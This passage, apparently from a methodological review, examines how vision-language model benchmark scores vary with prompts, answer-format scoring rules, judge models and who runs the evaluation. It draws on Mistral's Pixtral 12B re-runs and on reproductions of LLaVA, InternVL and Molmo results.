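| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 13.5 | 19.0 |

The two Qwen models score about the same when positions are given as English phrases. The older model, Qwen2.5-VL, scores 39 points higher than the newer one when positions are given in pixels, but more than 54 points lower when they are given on a 0–999 scale. Each model does better with the kind of coordinates its developers used in training. Qwen2.5-VL's 5.0% on the 0–999 scale is below chance because it read the numbers as pixels. In 53% of the trials, it chose the position that would have been closest to the object if the numbers had been pixels.

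The results show that a low score with coordinates doesn't mean a model can't find the object. Qwen3-VL could even use pixel coordinates when they were in the question. When asked which object was at a given point, it scored only 3.5 points lower than on the English version, a difference that could be due to chance. But the low score is not only a problem of reading out the answer, because clicking on a button by giving its pixel coordinates takes exactly the skill that Qwen3-VL lacked here. For that purpose, the 20% score may be a better guide than the 68.5% score.

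The effect was smaller in the two commercial models. Google's Gemini scored 94.5% with English phrases and 11 points lower with pixels, counting only replies the program could read. GPT-4o showed no significant loss. These results come from one dataset and one task, so the size of the effect on established benchmarks is unknown.

The paper is also unusually open about its mistakes. Five times, Frontera Del Valle recorded a model as performing at or near chance and then found that it had been answering correctly. Two of these cases were the token problems above. In the third, four models scored at chance simultaneously because the program compared positions in a shuffled list of options with positions in the original list. In the fourth, a commercial model returned ten empty replies out of ten because it had used all eight of its allowed tokens on reasoning. In the fifth, the answer key was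 wrong for 7 of 24 colours. None of these errors was visible in the scores, but all became obvious when someone read the replies.

### Judge models

InternVL's developers graded MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while VLMEvalKit uses GPT-4 Turbo. InternVL's warning about the two benchmarks concerns this difference in judges.

LLaVA-Bench's relative score is especially sensitive to the judge. InternVL 1.5 averaged 8.05 out of 10 and the reference answers averaged 8.58, which gives a relative score of 93.8. If another judge rated the references half a point lower but still gave InternVL 8.05, the score would rise to 99.6 without any change in the answers. Zhang and colleagues report 90.2 for the same model, 3.6 points lower than the developers' own result, but other parts of the protocol may also have differed.

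*VisionPsy-Nano* has a cleaner measurement, though not one between versions of GPT-4. Its developers graded their own model and LFM2.5-VL with three judges. The average covers all 17 benchmarks in the paper:

| Judge | MM-Vet, VisionPsy-Nano | MM-Vet, LFM2.5-VL | Average, VisionPsy-Nano | Average, LFM2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.3 | 36.0 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0 | 26.3 | 61.6 | 58.7 |
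| GPT-5-chat | 33.3 | 37.6 | 62.9 | 60.1 |

LFM2.5-VL's MM-Vet score varies by 11.3 points depending on the judge model. When GPT-5-chat grades both models, LFM2.5-VL leads VisionPsy-Nano by 4.3 points. The lead appears to be 10.6 points if LFM2.5-VL's 37.6 comes from GPT-5-chat and VisionPsy-Nano's 27.0 comes from GPT-4o-mini.

The developers emphasize that VisionPsy-Nano stays ahead overall, by 2.7 to 2.9 points, under every judge. This was worth checking because Qwen3.6-27B had also helped to train their model and might have favoured it. However, the average isn't very sensitive to the choice of judge, because nine of the 17 benchmarks don't use one. On the eight that do, with OCRBench converted to a 100-point scale, VisionPsy-Nano still leads by an average of 1.8, 2.3 or 2.0 points, depending on the judge. So the overall order holds, at least for these two models, but the order on single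 benchmarks is less secure. The winner changed on MM-Vet and on a test of following instructions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they could all miss the same mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in good answers to questions about images. One edit changed a dalmatian sitting on the grass to a labrador. People checked that each change was a real error that should lower the score. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen3.5 model, all with access to the image.

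When the judges rated one answer at a time, they gave the flawed answer the same score as the original in 24.6% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. They did better when they saw both answers and had to choose, failing to prefer the original in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases. The failure rates above 50% in the paper's abstract come from judging generated images, not text.

MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench both supply a reference answer, so the most relevant results are for judges that were also given one. These judges gave a perfect score to between 15.1% and 21.8% of the flawed answers. The test favoured the judges because each reference was identical to the flawed answer except for the error. When Khan and colleagues replaced the references with paraphrases, Gemini's failure rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%.

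The judges also changed their scores for edits that shouldn't matter. With the simplest instructions and no reference, Gemini kept the same score for only 43.4% of answers with a harmless change such as a paraphrase, compared with 32.3% of answers with a real error, so a different score is weak evidence that the judge detected the error. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation without lowering the score.

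Grading errors can leave rankings unchanged if they affect all models about equally. Rankings are more likely to change when one model makes mistakes that judges overlook, such as subtly wrong details in an otherwise fluent description.

Automatic graders can also agree poorly with human ones. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from MMHal, a grader based on GPT-4, with human counts of the hallucinations in models' replies, meaning claims that the image doesn't support. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.33 for replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.27 for InternVL3-8B and −0.02 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MMHal rates how serious hallucinations are as well as whether they occur, so it wouldn't match a count exactly. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 50 images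 per model. The paper's own grader was more consistent across models, but its correlations were no higher than 0.33.

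## What happened when Mistral re-ran rival models under one protocol?

Alibaba reported a ChartQA score of 83.0% for its open model Qwen2-VL 7B, but the model scored 41.2% when Mistral ran it. *Pixtral 12B*, the October 2024 paper on Mistral's own model, reports this difference and many others like it. Mistral re-ran every model it compared with Pixtral instead of copying published scores. It then tried to find out why the scores differed, and published its prompts, scoring rules and the results of each attempt. Few developers have examined their rivals' scores in such detail, though Mistral had an obvious interest in the outcome.

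### One prompt for each benchmark

Mistral used the same prompt for every model on a given benchmark. It chose wording that brought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to the scores OpenAI and Anthropic had published. This was a sensible safeguard against tuning the test to Pixtral, since the target scores did not depend on it. But the method selects prompts that suit GPT-4o and Claude. Mistral could also test Pixtral on these prompts during development, which no rival could do with its own model.

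The ChartQA prompt instructs the model to describe the image in detail, reason step by step, and end with "Final Answer:" and the answer. It then lists rules, such as leaving out units, adding a % sign to percentages and writing ratios as decimals. MathVista and MMMU share a prompt that has the same opening and last line as ChartQA's. The VQAv2 prompt is a short list of rules, and the DocVQA prompt is just the one-sentence format prompt that LLaVA-1.5 was trained on.

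On the three benchmarks with reasoning, the scorer accepted an answer only if it followed the words "Final Answer:" at the end of the reply. Mistral calls this exact match, but the rule seems to be strict only about how the scorer finds the answer. Neural Magic's *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct-quantized-w8a8* (2025), a results page from a company that compresses models, gives the rule's name in Mistral's software, and that name ends in "relaxed correctness". So ChartQA's 5% tolerance for numbers probably still applied once the scorer had found the answer.

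Where Mistral's prompts asked for reasoning, they reproduced the scores of the two target models, GPT-4o and Claude, fairly well. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for the same models, taken from their developers where possible. GPT-4o came within a point of those scores on MathVista, MMMU and ChartQA, and Claude was about three points low on two of the three. The match was worse on DocVQA, where GPT-4o got 88.9 instead of 92.8 and Claude got 90.3 instead of 95.2. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku got 74.6 on DocVQA, 14 points below its published score, although Mistral mentions only ChartQA as a problem for that model.

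### Why explicit instructions helped GPT-4o and hurt Qwen2-VL

Mistral compared its explicit prompts with vaguer ones like those it had found in common use. For example, "Select the correct answer from the options above" doesn't specify whether to reply with the option's letter or its text.

| Model | ChartQA, vague | ChartQA, explicit | VQAv2, vague | VQAv2, explicit | MMMU, vague | MMMU, explicit |
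|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 85.1 | 64.2 | 77.8 | 55.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6 | 87.6 | 50.2 | 70.7 | 48.6 | 68.0 |
| Pixtral 12B | 84.3 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 45.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 83.4 | 41.2 | 82.1 | 75.9 | 46.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 0.0 | 14.8 | 29.5 | 67.1 | 20.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 3.9 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 67.0 | 27.0 | 53.7 |

With the vague prompts, Qwen2-VL beats Claude on ChartQA by 44 points. With the explicit ones, Claude beats Qwen2-VL by 46.

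GPT-4o and Claude tend to answer vaguely worded questions in full sentences, which a strict scorer marks wrong, so their scores rise when the prompt specifies the answer format. Some of the rise may come from better answers, because the explicit prompt also asks for reasoning.

Qwen2-VL scores 83.4% with the vague prompt, almost the same as Alibaba's published score. Mistral suggests that smaller models do worse with explicit prompts because those prompts look unlike the ones in their training data. A model trained to answer short chart questions with a bare number will do so without instructions, and the scorer will accept it. With the long prompt, Qwen2-VL instead writes out its reasoning and phrases its final answer in a way the scorer doesn't recognize.

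The 0.0% for Llama-3.2 11B, an open model from Meta, can't measure how well it reads charts. The model would have got some of the 2,500 questions right by chance if the scorer had been able to parse its answers.

### Three levels of leniency

To find out how many right answers the strict rule was rejecting, Mistral scored the same replies again under three looser rules:

- Level 1 also accepts "Answer: 6", without the word "Final".
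- Level 2 also accepts the label when the model has put asterisks around it, which chat programs display as bold or italic type.
- Level 3 accepts a reply if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so "6000" would pass for "6".

These are the ChartQA scores:

| Model | Strict | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 41.2 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
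| Llama-3.2 11B | 14.8 | 20.4 | 29.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 33.8 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 79.1 |

Qwen2-VL gains 32.6 points at level 1, so most of its loss came from leaving out the word "Final". In another experiment that supports this, Mistral rewrote the prompt to ask for "Answer:" in bold, the form that Llama models use by default, and scored the replies strictly. Qwen2-VL got 74.0% on ChartQA, almost the same as when Mistral kept the original prompt and relaxed the scoring rule.

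The Llama-style prompt raised Llama-3.2 11B from 24.3% to 41.6% on MathVista and from 23.0% to 41.9% on MMMU. On ChartQA the model scored only 33.7% with that prompt, and level 2 grading didn't help much either. Most of its correct answers there seem to have been given in sentences without any label, which only the loosest grading rule could match.

Mistral warns that level 3 is too generous and includes it only as an upper limit. Pixtral's results suggest that level 3 may inflate scores only slightly, at least for some models. Pixtral's replies also contained descriptions of charts, and the many numbers in them could have matched the reference by accident. Yet its score rose by only 0.2 points between the strict rule and level 3, which is about five of the roughly 450 questions it had got wrong. If Llama's replies were similar, most of the answers counted in its 78.5% score were right.

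Mistral also had its language model Mistral Large write ten versions of the long prompt, and scored all the replies at level 3. Pixtral averaged 83.8% on ChartQA, and Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 11B each averaged about 77%. On MathVista, the averages were 56.4%, 53.7% and 42.1%, in the same order. The standard deviations across prompts were between 0.4 and 2.1 points, so the exact wording of the long prompt mattered little. But all ten versions were explicit, so the test doesn't measure how the models would do with a short prompt.

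### Reported, strict and custom scores

In an appendix, Mistral describes how it adjusted the test for each rival. For Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, it replaced the long prompt with a single line that varied by answer type, such as "Answer with a two decimal place floating point". For Llama, it used the Llama-style prompt and level 3. For Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), it combined these changes and added a rule to catch answers that stood alone on the last line of a long reply.

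| Model | MathVista, reported | MathVista, strict | MathVista, custom | ChartQA, reported | ChartQA, strict | ChartQA, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 63.2 | 36.1 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 67.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 58.2 | 53.7 | 63.7 | 83.0 | 41.2 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 51.5 | 24.3 | 47.9 | 83.4 | 14.8 | 78.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 51.6 | 12.3 | 43.2 | 84.1 | 27.0 | 76.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | 58.3 | 58.3 | – | 81.8 | 81.8 | – |

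LLaVA-OneVision is the clearest case. Its developers reported 63.2% on MathVista. Mistral measured 36.1% under its common protocol but 63.1% with a prompt suited to the model, so a rival had confirmed the published score almost exactly. Mistral's main results table leaves out the scores from custom prompts, and someone who saw only that table would have concluded that the developers' claim was badly inflated.

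The models' ranking depends on which set of scores is used. On MathVista, Pixtral comes first under the strict protocol but third, behind Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, when its rivals have custom settings. On ChartQA, it comes first with the strict scores, second with the custom ones and fourth with the reported ones. The ChartQA gap between first and last also shrinks from 67 points under the strict protocol to less than seven with custom settings.

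Looser scoring can't always make up for an unsuitable prompt. On MathVista, Qwen2-VL gets 53.7% under strict scoring and 55.2% at level 3, which credits any reply that contains the right answer. Both scores are below Pixtral's 58.3%. With its custom prompts, Qwen2-VL gets 63.7%, and at least part of the rise from its level 3 score must come from different answers.

The custom score may be too high, though, since it exceeds Alibaba's own by 5.5 points. A prompt that asks for two decimal places gives the model information about the answer that Pixtral didn't get. Llama-3.2 90B's custom ChartQA score of 91.7% is even more doubtful. Meta had reported 85.5%, the model averaged 80.1% over Mistral's ten prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 87.6% in the main test. Accidental matches at level 3 could explain some of the excess, or the run may have contained a mistake.

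Mistral's abstract claims that Pixtral "substantially outperforms" Llama-3.2 11B and Qwen2-VL 7B. Averaging the five benchmarks other than Mistral's own gives a rough check:

| Model | Strict | Custom |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 72.3 | – |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 62.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 44.1 | 66.2 |

The claim about Llama holds up, although Pixtral's lead falls from 28 points to six. Pixtral is also ahead of Llama's reported average of 69.8. The claim about Qwen2-VL depends on the protocol, since Pixtral's lead of almost ten points becomes a deficit of 2.6.

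Mistral adjusted the test for Qwen2-VL and not for Pixtral, so that result doesn't show that Qwen2-VL is the better model. Pixtral might also have gained from an adjusted test. In the earlier experiments, it got 84.3% with the vague ChartQA prompt, slightly more than the 83.4% Qwen2-VL got on its adjusted test. Mistral published no comparison in which both models got the same amount of prompt tuning.

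### The Molmo scores that Mistral could not recover

Custom settings brought LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, but not Molmo, close to their published scores on most benchmarks. On DocVQA, Molmo-7B-D scored 72.2 under all of Mistral's settings, while its developers had reported 92.2. On VQAv2, it scored 57.1 under the strict protocol and 70.0 with custom settings, while its developers had reported 85.6. The 72-billion-parameter Molmo also fell short of its published scores, by seven points on DocVQA and 11 on VQAv2.

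Deitke and colleagues describe two settings that could account for this. They trained Molmo on questions from VQAv2, DocVQA, ChartQA and other benchmarks, but didn't want it to use the benchmarks' clipped answer style in conversation. So they put a tag such as "vqa2:" before each of these questions. Molmo learned to answer in the benchmark's style when a question had the tag, and its developers included the tags when they measured its scores. None of the prompts in Mistral's appendix includes such a tag.

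They also cut each test image into as many as 36 pieces, three times as many as in training. In their own experiments, this raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 74.9 to 76.9. Even if the whole gain came from the four benchmarks that depend most on reading text, those four would have gained only 5.5 points each on average. That leaves most of the 20 missing points on DocVQA unexplained. The tags are the likelier cause, but this is an inference because Mistral published no run with them.

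The gap probably did not result from carelessness. Ai2's *Molmo* (2024), the project's code page, dates the release of the evaluation code to December 5, 2024, some weeks after Mistral's paper. It adds that most of the published numbers came from Ai2's own software rather than the faster engine vLLM, which Mistral's evaluation code uses by default. In *Reproduce results on AI2D and ChartQA*, NimrodShabtay1986, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face with no stake in the comparison, also reports lower scores than expected with the code from Molmo's page there, and asks for the prompt. The reply points to the new evaluation code.

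Deitke and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary by about 10% depending on the details of an evaluation, and that developers often don't provide their prompts.

Both DocVQA scores for Molmo are informative. The 92.2 shows how well the model reads documents when the evaluator knows which tag to use. Someone who uploads an invoice and asks an ordinary question won't know about the tags and may get replies more like the ones Mistral scored. Deitke and colleagues left the tags out when they asked people to rate Molmo's replies.

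### Does a wrong format count as a wrong answer?

Mistral reads the strict scores as evidence that its rivals are worse at following instructions. Instruction-following is reasonable to test, since a company's billing program can't use a correct total from a model's reply unless it appears where the program expects it. The formatting instruction was also clear, since the prompt gives it twice, the second time after the word "IMPORTANT". Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B followed it almost perfectly, gaining only 0.2 points on MathVista and ChartQA from looser scoring.

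Mistral also built a separate test, MM-MT-Bench, with 92 conversations about charts, tables, PDF pages and diagrams. GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, so a missing label can't ruin the score. Pixtral scored 6.05, Qwen2-VL 7B 5.45, Llama-3.2 11B 4.79, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 4.12 and Molmo-7B-D 3.72. Mistral chose the questions, but it reports that the test's scores have a correlation of 0.91 with ratings from a public site where people compare models' replies.

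Readers take the low scores in the ChartQA and MathVista columns as measures of chart reading and mathematics, but leaving out the word "Final" is not evidence that a model is bad at either.

Qwen2-VL nearly always followed the same instruction to write "Final Answer:" on MathVista and MMMU. Accepting "Answer:" added 32.6 points to its score on ChartQA, but only 0.6 on MathVista and nothing on MMMU. The problem was specific to chart questions, perhaps because Qwen2-VL had been trained to answer them in another format. In the EvalScope harness, the ChartQA prompt specifies "ANSWER:", and Qwen2-VL might have scored well under that rule.

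Pixtral's reliability also varies with the test. It lost 21 points in Hasan and Lwowski's experiment when unreadable replies counted as wrong. By Mistral's reasoning, that drop would mean Pixtral is bad at following instructions.

Whether a format failure should count against a model depends on whether the user can fix it. A developer who notices that Qwen2-VL writes "Answer:" can fix the problem by changing one line of the program. Someone who has to send the same prompt to many models and can't alter the software doesn't have that option, but this situation is much less common. Reports should therefore give separate numbers for accuracy and format. Qwen2-VL's ChartQA results, for example, could read "73.8% right, of which 32.6 points are in the wrong format". Mistral did this in part. Its main table prints level 3 scores under the strict ones for Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 11B, but not for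 LLaVA-OneVision or Molmo.

Human ratings avoid the problem of format, but they don't settle which model is better. The supplement to the conference version of *Molmo and PixMo* (2025) reproduces ratings from the public site Chatbot Arena as of November 13, 2024. Pixtral had 1085 points, Molmo-7B-D 1076, Qwen2-VL 7B 1068 and Llama-3.2 11B 1061. Pixtral's first place among these four agrees with Mistral's account, but its 17-point lead over Qwen2-VL means that people would prefer its reply about 52% of the time, and the error ranges overlap. In the paper's own comparison, with about 870 people, Pixtral came last of the four, with 1016 points to Qwen2-VL's 1025 and Molmo's 1056.

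### Replies and later use

Weights & Biases' *Mistral Unveils Multimodal Pixtral 12B*, a news item from the week of the launch, mentions a debate about whether the Qwen2-VL scores Mistral presented were valid. Mistral revised the numbers slightly between the launch and the paper. Qwen2-VL's ChartQA score is 41.2 in the paper but 38.6 in Mistral AI's *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024), in a sample output where Pixtral merges the results tables into one. Neither Alibaba nor Meta seems to have published a reply.

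The closest thing to an independent check came from Ai2, in its evaluation code and the results table in *Molmo and PixMo*. Deitke and colleagues used developers' own scores where they could, which gave Pixtral an average of 69.5 over 11 benchmarks. That puts Pixtral, which is first in Mistral's table, behind Llama-3.2 11B (69.8), LLaVA-OneVision 7B (72.0), Qwen2-VL 7B (73.7) and Molmo-7B-D (77.3). Ai2's table isn't neutral either, because one of the 11 benchmarks is a counting test that Ai2 made. Without it, Molmo's lead over Qwen2-VL falls from 3.6 points to 0.2.

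Mistral used the same method for its next vision model, Pixtral Large. It announced that the model scored 69.4% on MathVista, "outperforming all other models" in a common testing harness. The claim is consistent with Mistral's own tests in *Pixtral 12B*, where Qwen2-VL 72B scored 68.2% under the strict protocol. However, Alibaba's published score for Qwen2-VL 72B was 70.5%, and *Mistral’s Vision-Language Contender*, a newsletter article, noted that Pixtral Large fell short of that model's reported scores.

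Mistral released its prompts and scoring code as *Mistral Evals*, which covers the five public benchmarks and MM-MT-Bench. Others have used it mainly to compare versions of the same model. Red Hat (2025) ran it on Pixtral, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models before and after quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model runs faster. The 8-bit versions kept about 99% or more of their original accuracy.

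Neural Magic's page for Qwen2.5-VL 7B uses the strict rule for MMMU and MathVista, but for ChartQA it uses the level 3 rule, which accepts the reference answer anywhere in the reply and which Mistral had meant only as an illustration. The original model scored 86.44 on ChartQA and the compressed one 86.16, and those two scores can be compared fairly. The 86.44 isn't comparable with Pixtral's 81.8, even though both came from Mistral's software, because Pixtral's score was graded under the strict rule.

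## Does it matter who runs the evaluation?

At least four scores have been reported for LLaVA-OneVision 7B on MathVista. The developers reported 63.2%, while Mistral got 36.1% with a common prompt and 63.1% with a tailored one. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, the paper on the model's successor, lists 58.5%. Anyone who builds a comparison table has to pick one of these scores, which differ mainly because of who ran the model and how much effort they put into the evaluation.

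### Where the numbers in a table come from

Developers who evaluate their own model want it to look good, so they typically err by choosing a protocol that flatters it, such as a prompt picked after trying many on the test questions, or a vote over 32 samples. They also know the right template, the best image settings and any special tags from training, so they rarely underrate their own model by accident. One developer's scores may come from more than one program. For example, InternVL's developers produced ten of their reported results for InternVL 1.5 with their own code and four with VLMEvalKit.

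Authors copy many other scores from earlier papers. This saves them from running the rival model themselves, and the score reflects its own developers' tuning. The usual errors are clerical, such as a lost asterisk, a different split, or a figure that the developers have since revised. The copied score also usually comes from a different protocol than the new model's, and the person copying it can't correct for that.

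A team can instead run the rival's model itself. Both models then get the same protocol, but the team rarely puts as much effort into the rival's. Over months of development, it sees its own model fail in many small ways and adjusts the prompt, the image size or the answer extraction each time. The rival may get one run with default settings. This favours the new model even if nobody cheats, because a team is more likely to suspect a bug when its own model scores low than when a rival does. Mistral did look for the cause of its rivals' low scores, and this raised one score from 36.1% to 63.1%.

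Outside evaluators have no model of their own in the comparison, but they know less about each model than its developers do and often reach it through a hosting company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested several open language models on the same science questions through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One route to Amazon's hosting service dropped the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Most such faults lower scores. Epoch also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one, which is a problem for outside evaluators because they want to test new models as soon as they can.

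Errors tend to raise the scores that developers report for their own models and lower the scores that others get. If an outside score is lower than the published one, the error may be in either evaluation. Matching scores are good evidence that both are right, since errors in opposite directions would usually make them differ.

### The baselines in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5

The claim that LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's larger model beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 benchmarks depends on how well the Qwen model was run. The LLaVA developers say they tested their own models with LMMs-Eval and its default prompts. Their description of the tests doesn't mention Qwen2.5-VL, and the results table doesn't show whether the Qwen scores came from the same software or from Alibaba.

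Another team's table provides a check on one benchmark, AI2D with masked labels. The LLaVA paper lists 82.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the InternVL3.5 report lists 83.9. The LLaVA model scored 84.2, so it leads Qwen by 1.6 points using the first figure and 0.3 using the second.

A similar handicap on the other benchmarks could change which model wins more often. Adding one point to every Qwen2.5-VL-7B score would reduce the LLaVA model's wins from 18 to 11, with two ties and 14 losses. However, a single benchmark can't show that the Qwen scores are too low in general.

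The same table may underrate LLaVA's own previous model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Its scores for that model exactly match those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 on AI2D, ChartQA, MMMU and RealWorldQA. They are 3.0 points lower on DocVQA, possibly because of a different split, and 4.7 points lower on MathVista, where Zhang and colleagues also got 63.2%. The new model scored 69.6% on MathVista, a gain of 11.1 points over the 58.5% in the table but only 6.4 over the older figure. A software change between 2024 and 2025 could have unintentionally caused the lower MathVista score.

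### What the shared evaluation projects fix

Shared software removes some of these problems by putting every model through the same code. Three projects do this for vision-language models, and each leaves something open:

| Project | The same for every model | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| LMMs-Eval | Questions, scoring code and a log of every reply | How well the code for each model suits that model |
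| VLMEvalKit | Written replies, and a fixed order of extraction steps | The prompt, which developers can replace for their own model |
| VHELM | Prompts without worked examples, and automatic scoring | Whether the common prompt suits a given model |

Zhang and colleagues built LMMs-Eval because developers' own test scripts differed in how they prepared the data, processed the replies and calculated the scores. LMMs-Eval users can run several models on any of more than 50 benchmarks with one command.

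LMMs-Eval has close ties to LLaVA. Chunyuan Li, who helped create LLaVA, is also an author of LMMs-Eval. Haotian Liu, the first author of both 2023 LLaVA papers, co-wrote the LMMs-Eval launch announcement. *Accelerating the Development of Large Multimodal Models with LMMs-Eval*, as the announcement is titled, reports that the LLaVA team used the software to test hundreds of newly trained checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on 20 to 30 datasets and then made targeted improvements. LMMs-Lab, the group behind the software, also hosts training data for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

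There is no sign that anyone adjusted the scoring to favour LLaVA, and the code is public. But a team that uses LMMs-Eval scores to guide improvements to its models will end up with models that suit LMMs-Eval's prompts. Other developers can also use the scores this way. Li and colleagues encourage them to add their own models to LMMs-Eval, because each model does best with particular prompts and setting these up takes a developer's knowledge.

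A reduced version, LMMs-Eval Lite, cuts about 90,000 questions to 9,000. Zhang and colleagues checked that scores on the reduced sets tracked scores on the full ones, but only for six versions of LLaVA. They warn that the reduced version isn't designed for full comparisons between model families.

VLMEvalKit's maintainers say they don't aim to reproduce the exact numbers in other papers, for two reasons. Their software always grades written replies, while some benchmarks are graded on the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. It also gives every model the same prompt by default, while some models need their own. The maintainers therefore invite developers to add a prompt for their model, and *VLMEvalKit* describes how a model's code can use a different prompt for each benchmark. This lowers the risk of underrating a model, but the scores for one benchmark on the OpenVLM Leaderboard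 can then come from a mix of standard prompts and prompts that developers wrote for that benchmark.

VLMEvalKit isn't fully separate from the models it tests either. Anyone who makes three major contributions, such as adding a model, can join the paper's author list. That list includes a Zhe Chen, and the first author of the original InternVL paper has the same name. The two harness teams also overlap on *MMBench*, by Liu, Duan and colleagues, whose author list includes Haodong Duan, the first author of *VLMEvalKit*, and Bo Li and Yuanhan Zhang, who helped write LMMs-Eval.

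*VHELM* (2024) has the clearest claim to independence, since it comes from researchers at Stanford and three other institutions that had developed none of the 22 models they tested. They sampled at most 1,000 questions for each task and released all the prompts and raw replies. They also rewrote questions as multiple choice where they could, so that a program could grade the answers by exact match. The rewriting makes the comparison inexpensive and uniform, but VHELM scores may not be comparable with scores on the original benchmarks as a result.

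VHELM and VLMEvalKit give different impressions of open models. VHELM reports that closed models did significantly better than open ones, and suggests that the open models may have failed to follow even simple instructions. On VLMEvalKit's OpenVLM Leaderboard in February 2025, five of the top ten models were open, and none of the ten was a GPT, Gemini or Claude model. On a separate leaderboard for reasoning, however, the top five were all closed. The two projects tested different models at different times, so progress in open models probably explains much of the contrast. Differences in grading may also contribute, because VLMEvalKit can use a language model to extract answers that VHELM's exact match would reject.

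### LLaVA-1.5, run again

Zhang and colleagues re-ran both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with LMMs-Eval. Some of the published scores came back almost unchanged and others fell by more than ten points:

| Benchmark | 7 billion, developers | 7 billion, re-run | 13 billion, developers | 13 billion, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| ScienceQA, questions with an image | 66.8 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
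| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 65.4 | 59.6 | 72.5 | 66.1 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 46.1 | 61.3 | 48.7 |

The re-run confirms the developers' claim on GQA, which a program grades by comparing short answers. The larger model also scores 85.9 on POPE in both the re-run and the developers' results.

LLaVA-Bench scores fell by 5.8 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one in the re-run. The most likely reason is a different version of the judge model, because both sizes dropped by about the same amount while scores on GQA and POPE didn't change. Random variation in the answers is a less likely explanation, since the original LLaVA's score on these questions had a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. The drops would be 3.8 and 4.6 points if measured against the lower scores in the first version of the LLaVA-1.5 paper. The larger model still led by 6.5 points in the re-run, compared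 with 7.1 in the developers' results.

The much larger drop on TextVQA is probably due to the text hints that LLaVA-1.5's developers included in the prompt. A reader unaware of these hints might conclude that the published score was inflated by 12 points.

On ScienceQA, the smaller model scored 3.6 points higher in the re-run than in the developers' own evaluation, a difference of about 73 of the 2,017 questions. A re-run therefore doesn't always produce a lower score.

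Results tables from independent evaluations need checking too. Zhang and colleagues list 4,114 questions for the full ScienceQA test in one table and 4,241 in another. They label their SEED-Bench scores as image accuracy, but give the number of questions as 17,990, which includes the video questions.

### InternVL 1.5 under three evaluators

InternVL's developers published their test logs, so it is possible to compare their results for InternVL 1.5 with those of Zhang and colleagues in detail:

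| Benchmark | InternVL's own code | LMMs-Eval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 53.5 | 61.5 | +8.0 |
| DocVQA, validation | 90.5 | 92.4 | +1.9 |
| ChartQA | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| MME (points out of 2,800) | 2,191.9 | 2,183.6 | −8.3 |
| AI2D | 80.7 | 79.0 | −1.7 |
| MMMU, validation | 45.2 | 43.1 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 93.8 | 90.2 | −3.6 |

The differences go in both directions, as expected from ordinary differences between protocols. If the developers had tuned their tests to inflate the results, most of the outside scores should be clearly lower. The largest difference by far is on MathVista, where the outside score is higher. The developers also ran VLMEvalKit, which gave 54.4% on MathVista, close to the score from their own code and far from the LMMs-Eval score.

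All three programs used the same 1,000 questions, so the split doesn't explain the eight-point difference. A general fault in one of the installations, such as shrunken images, is also unlikely. It should have affected ChartQA, where small labels matter, but the ChartQA scores are identical.

In the logs from InternVL's own code, the model got 216 of 418 whole-number answers right but none of the 40 decimal answers. A model that gets half of the whole-number answers right should get some decimals right too, so the code probably misread decimals or compared them wrongly. If half of the decimal answers were right, the score would rise by two points to 55.5%. If all 40 were right, it would be 57.5%, so decimals can explain at most half of the gap.

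The rest probably comes from the prompt or from answer extraction. VLMEvalKit's log marks only 545 of the 1,000 replies as "prefetched", which seems to mean that the software could extract the answer without a language model. If so, a second model extracted the answer from nearly half of the replies, and a different extraction model or instruction could easily change dozens of results. Other harnesses use different setups. EvalScope, for example, requires MathVista answers in a box without units, prompts the model to reason step by step on multiple-choice questions, and compares numbers by value.

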